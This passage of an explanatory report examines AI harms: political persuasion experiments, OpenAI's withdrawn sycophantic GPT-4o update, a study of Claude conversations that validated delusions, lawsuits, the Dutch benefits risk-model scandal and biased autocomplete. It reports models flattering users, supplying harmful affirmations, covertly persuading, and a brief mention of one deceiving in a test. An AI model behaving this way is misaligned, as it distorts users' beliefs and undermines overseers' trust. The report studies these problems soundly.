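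A false claim also works through a person's reasoning, but it gives that reasoning a false premise. Someone who changed her mind because of an invented statistic would probably want to reconsider if she found out, but she may not find out. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the speaker had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Participants could weigh the arguments they heard, but seem to have had little ability to check the evidence during a quick exchange.

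Distrust of a model might give people some protection from propaganda, but it can also help them keep mistaken beliefs. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned participants that the model was biased against their party, the correction of their mistaken beliefs shrank by 28 per cent. Most of the effect remained, so the protection distrust offers is also limited.

### Whether people would have these conversations

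Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were paid to take part and agreed to chat. The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the later experiments after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The models in the 2025 study are now obsolete, and newer ones may be more persuasive, but it would still be difficult to get people to talk to them about politics.

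Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who did not have to talk about politics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began to argue against the participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

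Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a simple question of support for a monthly payment of $1,500, those shifts are about 1 and 21 percentage points. Weak models don't explain the small effect of hidden persuasion, because the two models behind the chatbot moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when they argued openly in a separate test with paid participants.

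One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. The hidden persuader mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Rarity explains only part of the difference. Even among people whose chatbot did argue with them, the estimated effect was only 0.068, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

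So the same capability had very different effects depending on how a company used it and what people wanted to talk about. This is fairly strong evidence that the main risks lie in deployment and in social and cultural systems, at least for hidden persuasion. The evidence is limited because Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions, did not train it to persuade, and studied only one issue over eight weeks. A 1-point shift, if real, could also decide a close election.

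People sometimes raise politics themselves. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. These shares are small, but the total number of conversations is very large. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, reports that millions of Americans were using chatbots for election information, and that the chatbots got some voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Such a conversation could influence a vote even if nobody had told the model to persuade.

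Campaigns can also start the conversation instead of waiting for a voter to mention politics, although the voter can still ignore the message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. These exchanges may also be harder to monitor. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect hidden persuasion by asking a public chatbot the same questions over time, but auditors cannot as easily access a campaign's private exchanges with voters.

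## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and assistants that please their users

In the persuasion experiments, someone told the model which position to argue for. A chatbot can also distort people's judgement by agreeing with what they already think. Researchers call this sycophancy, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. It then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, from training to release.

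### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot was telling them they were geniuses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. More worryingly, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

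Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. On Monday it began moving all users back to an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI described that earlier version, from late March, as more balanced, but it had some of the same fault. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Those gains and the flattery were in the same weights, so the company could not easily keep the gains without the flattery. The late March version may also be the March version of GPT-4o that did so well in the persuasion experiments.

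### How small changes tipped the training

OpenAI makes each update by further post-training, including reinforcement learning. Several reward signals determine which replies are reinforced, based on such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

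An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
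| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If a single change moves a tenth of the weight to user approval, the candid reply still scores higher, so an engineer who tested either of two such changes alone would have found nothing wrong. With both changes in place, the flattering reply scores higher and training favours flattery.

User ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up records how a reply felt at the time. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had drifted towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies. It has not published the weights it gave to each signal, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the fault came from the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company came to a more definite conclusion internally, that training had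 given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI tested the finished model in several ways before releasing it. The offline tests, which measure skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

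The A/B test was very unlikely to catch this fault, because training had pushed the model towards replies that users like, and the test then measured whether users liked them. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not what users liked about the replies.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user. But OpenAI had not explicitly told its testers to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it, although the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Anthropic, by contrast, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

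The company then had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease. It went with the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks now, because a company that dropped every update somebody disliked would release very little. Still, following up on the unease would have taken little effort. A few hundred conversations in which users proposed obviously bad ideas would probably have exposed the flattery.

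OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

### Locating the fault and its causes

The fault was in the model, whose weights gave it a propensity to flatter users. That propensity was misaligned because it went against OpenAI's guidelines for the model's behavior. But it had little in common with the power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument. The model was doing what training had rewarded, so it needed no hidden aim to do this, and greater intelligence would not obviously have made it more candid.

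The causes included a product signal that shaped the weights, a release process that approved them, and the company's commercial reasons to want a chatbot that people enjoyed. OpenAI's response allows a rough counterfactual test of the first two. Restoring older weights reduced the flattery while the release process and the market stayed the same. OpenAI also changed the system prompt without changing the weights, and wrote that this mitigated much of the negative impact, though it published no measurement. A stricter release rule would have protected users from this update completely by keeping the flattering model inside the company.

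The role of commercial pressure is harder to test. By April 2025 the team that ran ChatGPT had come to treat the rate at which people returned each day or week as an important measure, and OpenAI needed to justify a very high valuation. Anthropic sold a chatbot in the same market and still had a test for sycophancy, so competition did not force OpenAI to go without one.

Events after the repair are better evidence that the pressure matters. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default, a model that validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.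 OpenAI had reduced the fault through better training but still had the same reason to bring some of it back.

### Looking for the same behaviour in ordinary use

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Few of these cases can be due to an update that lasted four days, and a crisis during a conversation may have had other causes. Severe cases alone also cannot show how common the behaviour is.

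In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above nature when she would not do so herself, or draft a public comment for her that does not express her view.

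A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion, on a scale from none to severe.

| What may be distorted | How the potential arises | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant's replies could give the user a false picture of reality | It confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgements | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | The user does this systematically |
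| Actions | The user hands over decisions that depend on personal values | The user does this for many decisions in different parts of life |

To protect privacy, the study used AI models instead of people to read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. On a separate set of examples, over 95 per cent of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's.

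Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three kinds, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

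The assistant most often fed false beliefs by agreeing emphatically with what the user already suspected, for example that relatives or the secret services were following him. It seldom started them by making something up. The user then built on the agreement and came back for more. This closely resembles what OpenAI described in April, but it occurred in another company's model eight months later. Anthropic's early test for sycophancy had evidently not eliminated the problem.

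### How a rare effect becomes a large one

Sharma and colleagues convert their rate into a number by assuming a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

0.00076 × 100,000,000 = 76,000 conversations a day.

The rate comes from Claude and the volume is hypothetical, so this illustrates scale. It also counts conversations, and one person may have many. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. Some of them would have been ill without ever using a chatbot, so the figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

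Very low rates are also sensitive to small classification errors. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The reported agreement with human raters does not rule this out, because it treats the two as agreeing when humans rated a case moderate and Opus rated it severe. The first filter caused errors in the other direction by removing a little over 10 per cent of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

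A larger difficulty is that a conversation with potential for harm may not lead to any. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's medicines and much of what the patient knows about her illness. The doctor could abuse this position, but most patients are better off for having a doctor. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and of distorted value judgements in none.

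These figures are probably too low as a count of people who were misled, because many would never notice or would not come back to complain. They could also overestimate the harm Claude caused, since somebody who already thinks the neighbours are spying on him might have found agreement from a friend or an online forum if Claude had disagreed. The study has no comparison group of similar people without an assistant, and it examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow anyone over time.

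### What users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by classifying over 500,000 further conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June does not seem to explain the whole rise, because a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump and the increase continued over several months.

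Part of the rise may come from a change in who leaves ratings. As models make fewer plain mistakes, people have less reason to complain about them, and personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer but fell by the end of the year, so it is unclear whether the underlying problem was still growing.

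The ratings are the most useful part of this data because they are the kind of signal that OpenAI had added to its training. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave much lower ratings than average, but people who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave higher ones. Developers can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to detect regret, but the ratings are little help in finding mistakes that users have not noticed.

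This doesn't prove that people prefer distortion. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more candid reply to the same message. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. Developers use such models in training to predict which replies people will favour. The researchers wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit disempowering answers from Claude and used the preference model to select one of 32 replies to each. This did not much change how common such answers were. So ordinary training methods need not make the problem worse, as OpenAI's did in April, but they can't be relied on to remove it.

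### The states' lawsuits and OpenAI's reply

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. The states, which have yet to prove any of their claims, cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency.

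Most of these allegations concern deployment: what OpenAI told its customers, the age rating it gave its app, safeguards users could easily get round, and models it allegedly released after too little testing. Deployment is a sensible target for a consumer protection suit, since a company can be at fault for how it sells a product even if nobody knows how to build a perfect one.

The lawsuits' claims about OpenAI's intent go further than the public evidence. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and then abused that trust. Florida had already sued in June, and Shanley, in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*, reports that its complaint portrays ChatGPT as deliberately designed to foster emotional dependence. PPC Land notes that Florida quotes OpenAI's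 own admission about GPT-4o, but that admission describes a mistake. The reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries suggests something between a mistake and a plan. A company that chooses among versions of a chatbot partly by how many people return to it can end up with one that flatters users, even if nobody intended that.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That is reassuring about most teenagers but is very weak evidence about the few who may be at risk. If 99 teenagers use a chatbot for ten minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, the average is under 15 minutes. The heaviest users are also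 the ones to worry about. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

The company added that it wants policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". This position suits a defendant, but the reception of GPT-5 suggests it has some merit. A developer that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose users to one that does not, and a suit against a single company leaves its rivals with the same incentive to keep their chatbots agreeable. The states have had some success in spreading the rules they win. Levy reports that after Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement in August, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

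## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: great harm from a simple system

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a better guide to how much harm people can do with a weak system than the cases so far, which have mostly involved some of the most capable language models of their time. For years the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay large sums. One of the authorities' tools was a self-learning model whose only output was a risk score for each application.

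Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines this model in detail but calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. Much of the harm came from what officials did after choosing whom to check.

### How the risk model worked

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. The state covers part of what parents pay a registered day-care centre, from a third of the cost for high-income families to as much as 96 per cent for low-income ones. It pays in advance, works out the exact entitlement later and reclaims any surplus. Few families can predict their income and childcare hours exactly, so such a scheme will produce many corrections even if everyone is honest.

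In 2013 the tax authorities, who ran the scheme, adopted the "risk classification model". Its developers built it by comparing past applications that officials had classed as correct with those classed as incorrect. An application's score was the sum of its points on several dozen risk factors. The more a new application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. They sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for a manual check and stopped those families' payments at once.

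One of the inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and Amnesty International found that people without Dutch nationality got higher scores as a result. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because a model that adds points for not being Dutch treats otherwise identical applications differently. The training method could also have made old suspicions look justified. If officials had checked foreign applicants more often, they would have found more of those applicants' mistakes, and the model would have learned to select more foreign applicants for checking.

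### From a missing signature to full repayment

The manual check was a weak safeguard because the official who made it saw the score without any reasons for it. She couldn't tell whether the score came from something odd in the application or from the applicant's citizenship, so she had nothing specific to confirm or dismiss. It would have been natural to assume that something was wrong and to keep looking until she found a problem.

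It is difficult to know how far officials deferred to the scores, because the rules could have led them to the same decisions anyway. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share, was enough for the tax authorities to reclaim everything the family had received and stop future payments. An official who ignored the score could still have found the missing signature and demanded the whole sum. The tax authorities could have tested whether the scores influenced officials by giving them the same files with and without scores and comparing how often they alleged fraud.

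Full repayment hit poor families hardest. Suppose a poor family's childcare costs 20,000 euros a year and the state reimburses 96 per cent, leaving the parents to pay 800 euros. If they pay 100 euros too little, they may have to return all 19,200 euros they received. A high-income family that made the same mistake would owe about 6,700 euros, because it would have received less.

An even simpler rule then made the debts harder to pay. If an official had labelled a parent a fraudster, and the parent had received more than 10,000 euros in a year or owed more than 3,000 in total, the tax authorities recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking. These parents could not repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the 3,000-euro threshold served only to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans. The threshold required no machine learning, yet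 it may have contributed as much as the risk model to families' financial crises. Families lost their homes, fell ill from stress and broke up.

### Political pressure, courts and ignored warnings

From 2011 the government took an increasingly harsh line on benefit fraud. The tax authorities had to show that their new detection methods recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the costs. That gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not an accusation was correct. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

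Parliament investigated twice. The first committee reported in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented. It also found violations of the basic principles of the rule of law, according to a 2024 letter from the Dutch cabinet (Kabinet). The second investigation examined how this could have happened, and its report, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "Blind to people and justice", blames all three branches of government. The cabinet and parliament made flawed laws that erased the distinction between deliberate fraud and honest mistakes, and they left some of the errors in place for almost two decades. The agencies acted unlawfully, and the administrative courts failed to protect people even though they knew how devastating the results were. Members of parliament and journalists had also pushed for a tougher line.

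This strongly supports the social answer, although the second committee's task was to examine government policy and services, so it could be expected to find most of the faults there. It also found that the technology had made the harm worse, through unsubstantiated risk scores and the sharing of unlawfully processed data.

In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman published a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The scandal became widely known only in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authorities 2.75 million euros in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of applicants' nationality, and another 3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate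 blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

Besides losing money, parents were denied equal treatment, because the system scored them partly by citizenship. They were also denied due process, because they could not answer accusations that the tax authority refused to explain. Both gave them good reason to stop trusting the state.

### The number of victims and the state of compensation

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of official answers to its questions. The government had spent about 6.9 billion euros on the recovery operation and budgeted 11.3 billion in total. Every recognised parent gets at least 30,000 euros, and the average after a full assessment is about 40,400. These compensation figures don't show how much the tax authorities had reclaimed, which was easily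 tens of thousands of euros per family. The chair of the second inquiry mentioned a demand for 125,000 euros, according to the House's *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

The number of victims is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. The recovery operation had accepted them on the grounds that the tax authorities stopped their benefits without first sending a letter, but mailing records suggest that many did get one. The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, called the article incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the records show only that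 a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. She also refused to reassess the cases, partly to spare parents more uncertainty. Even if NRC's sources are right, roughly 24,000 victims remain.

Compensation is also slow. By June 2026 parents had made more than 20,000 claims for further damage, and the cabinet wants to settle them all by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH, the foundation that most claimants choose, was completing about 300 cases a month in September and would have to reach at least 675. The state may also owe more than it planned for. In December van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, about a new court ruling that holds the state liable for harm to the children of one victim.

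The recovery operation has repeated some of the old faults, though the risk model played no part in this. Judges have ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed the date 14,083 times (79 per cent).

### Changing the model or the law

A more accurate model could have made matters worse, because it predicted which applications were incorrect and the law punished small errors as if they were fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 of 100,000 applications contain a small mistake and officials have time to check 5,000. As in the example above, each family that made a mistake is 100 euros short and has received 19,200 euros. The table shows how much officials would demand from these families in total.

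| How officials choose the 5,000 cases | Mistakes found | Law reclaims everything | Law reclaims only the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with no model | 500 | €9.6 million | €0.05 million |
| Weak model | 1,000 | €19.2 million | €0.1 million |
| Perfect model | 5,000 | €96 million | €0.5 million |

Under the harsh law, the perfect model does ten times as much damage as no model. Even the perfect model leads to far smaller demands under the proportionate law than random checks did under the harsh one. The ratio depends on the invented amounts, but better detection raises the total damage whenever the penalty is far too large for the mistake.

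The table leaves out the families who had made no mistake but whose payments stopped during the check. There would be 4,000 of them with the weak model and none with the perfect one, so a more accurate model would have helped these families a good deal. A model that could tell fraud from honest mistakes might have helped even more, but its developers would have needed reliable past examples of each, and the tax authorities had been confusing the two.

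A proportionate law would have prevented most of the ruinous debts even if the model had stayed the same. It would also have changed how officials behaved, because the tax authorities could no longer have justified a large search for small mistakes by the money it recovered. With the weak model, 5,000 checks would have brought in 100,000 euros, or 20 euros per check, which would hardly have paid for an official's time. But reforming the law alone would not have secured equal treatment, because parents without Dutch citizenship would still have faced more checks and more suspended payments.

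Removing the model would have ended that form of unequal selection, but officials also selected people by nationality themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. They needed only a database query and the assumption that nationality was a sign of fraud. The harsh policy also began two years before the model, and the pressure to recover money would have remained if the model had been removed.

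The government's criteria for compensation fit this picture. To decide whether officials were biased against a parent, the recovery operation looks for five things, according to the Ministerie van Financiën:

- stopping the benefit without an individual assessment;
- asking for too many documents;
- conducting a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- not asking for missing information;
- cutting or refusing the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

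A high risk score is not among the criteria. This is only weak evidence that the model mattered little, because the criteria concern how officials treated parents, not how they selected them. The compensation figures do not show how many wrongful recoveries began with a high score, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of those recoveries would have been prevented by removing the model.

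The answer also depends on which value is at stake. The law mattered most in causing the debts. The model contributed more to the unequal treatment than to the debts, though officials' own searches also played a part. Due process depended mainly on whether the tax authorities were willing to give reasons, which they could have done with or without a model.

### Whether a weak system is a guide to stronger ones

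The case shows that serious harm does not require a highly capable system. Supporters of the social answer can also plausibly argue that an institution that misuses a simple score will do more damage with a stronger system. In the example, a modern language model could read all 100,000 files instead of 5,000, find all 10,000 mistakes and raise the total under the harsh law to 192 million euros. The House of Representatives inquiry found that the underlying patterns were still in place in 2024 and warned that the scandal "could happen again tomorrow".

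But the same language model could also tell a parent which signature was missing and help her supply it before anyone stopped her benefit. The tax authorities had often refused to tell parents even that much. Whether more capability helps or harms in such a case depends largely on what the institution wants from it.

A reasonable objection is that the Dutch risk model only received an application and returned a number. It had no opportunity to choose a target or deceive anyone, as Mythos 5 did in the UK test. An agent with a propensity to pursue its task too far could add a separate route to harm, for example by inventing evidence to meet a recovery target, even in an office with fair rules. The Dutch case can show how much the law and institutions matter when capability is low, but not what happens as capability rises. It is also a single case, studied because it went so badly, so it can't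 show how often weak systems cause harm.

The scandal also damaged tens of thousands of families, which is a national disgrace but far below the scale of catastrophic harm. The Dutch could still investigate, replace their government and pay compensation, whereas Carlsmith's argument concerns a loss of power that nobody can reverse. The case still gives some support to the capability answer. Parliament took until December 2020 to establish what the tax authorities had done, even though the risk model could not resist correction. Institutions this slow would have even more trouble with a system that worked against them.

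## Whether AI writing tools narrow opinion and culture

Someone whose opinions have drifted because of a writing assistant may not notice, whereas the Dutch parents knew that something had gone wrong, even if nobody would tell them what. Some critics think the main danger from AI is this kind of unnoticed change in what people care about or how they see themselves, with no attack or accident to investigate.

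### What the critics fear losing

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues that calling AI "superhuman" encourages people to value human agency and autonomy less. She says systems like ChatGPT feel nothing and have no sense of their place in the world, so even the most ordinary person does vastly more than the most powerful AI. At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who warns about losing control to superhuman AI, how a machine without empathy or self-reflection could become more than human just by solving problems faster. She agrees with him that unreliable systems are dangerous in defence and critical infrastructure. She objects to the term "superhuman" because she thinks people who measure themselves against a machine's speed lose sight of what else they value in being human.

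One reply is that "superhuman" usually just means better than people at some task. A chess program can be superhuman in this sense without making anyone think less of chess players. Vallor's point also does not weaken the capability argument, because a system could take power from people without being conscious. Her claim is about how the word affects people who hear it. A researcher could test this by describing the same system to some people as superhuman and to others as fast, then measuring how readily each group gives up its own judgement.

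Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. The date places AI beside industrialisation as a social question. In October, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He also said that many of the ethical principles are already known but the institutions to apply them are lacking. On this view, the damage would include decisions about life or freedom for which no person is responsible. Something close to this has already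 happened, when a Dutch official stopped a family's payments because of an unexplained score.

In *Reason v. Rule*, the essayist John Ganz (2026) argues that AI puts human judgement at risk. He borrows Aristotle's distinction between *techne*, skill that follows rules, and *phronesis*, the practical wisdom to see what a particular situation requires, which comes only from long experience. He thinks AI can have *techne* but never *phronesis*, and he fears that people will also come to treat moral and artistic questions as procedures. His evidence is mostly impressions, such as that young people seem to know the names of fewer artists, politicians and works of art.

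None of these three fears depends on a model being misaligned or very capable, so they all support the view that the main risks lie in social and cultural systems. They are hard to measure, but researchers have measured narrower effects, such as whether an assistant changes a writer's opinion and whether it makes different people's writing more alike. These results are still relevant to the larger fears, because someone who adopts an opinion from an assistant without noticing has not exercised much judgement.

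### Autocomplete that takes a side

The best evidence that AI writing tools can influence people without their noticing comes from experiments with autocomplete, which offers to finish a writer's sentence. In two experiments, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues asked 2,582 people to write a short essay on a public issue. A language model offered some of them phrases that favoured one side, which they could accept by pressing a key. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

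In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words. The effect was weaker in another group, who read the model's arguments as a list and then wrote without help.

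The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, except in the control group.

Roughly three quarters of the participants who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Warning people about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling them afterwards, said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. An earlier experiment with more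 than 1,500 people found a similar effect. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. They replayed writing sessions to 19 people who had used an opinionated assistant and asked them what they had been thinking. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had decided what to say next. Writers then judged the suggestion instead of searching their memories for an idea, and built on what they had accepted. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. In the logs of 1,291 sessions, seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers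 had accepted directly. Part of this link may exist because the assistant also responded to what the writer had already typed.

These results mostly support the deployment answer. Instructing the assistant to take a side was a deployment choice, and so was putting its arguments inside the writer's own sentence, which had more effect than listing them. The models were old, so the effect evidently does not require great capability. The experiments show what someone could do with a biased assistant, but they did not measure how biased ordinary assistants are, and they tracked opinions only in the short term. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot found almost no effect, partly because the relevant subject seldom came up in conversation, whereas an essay assignment guarantees that people write about it. Outside the laboratory, the effect depends heavily on how often people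 write about politics with an assistant switched on.

### How alike the answers are

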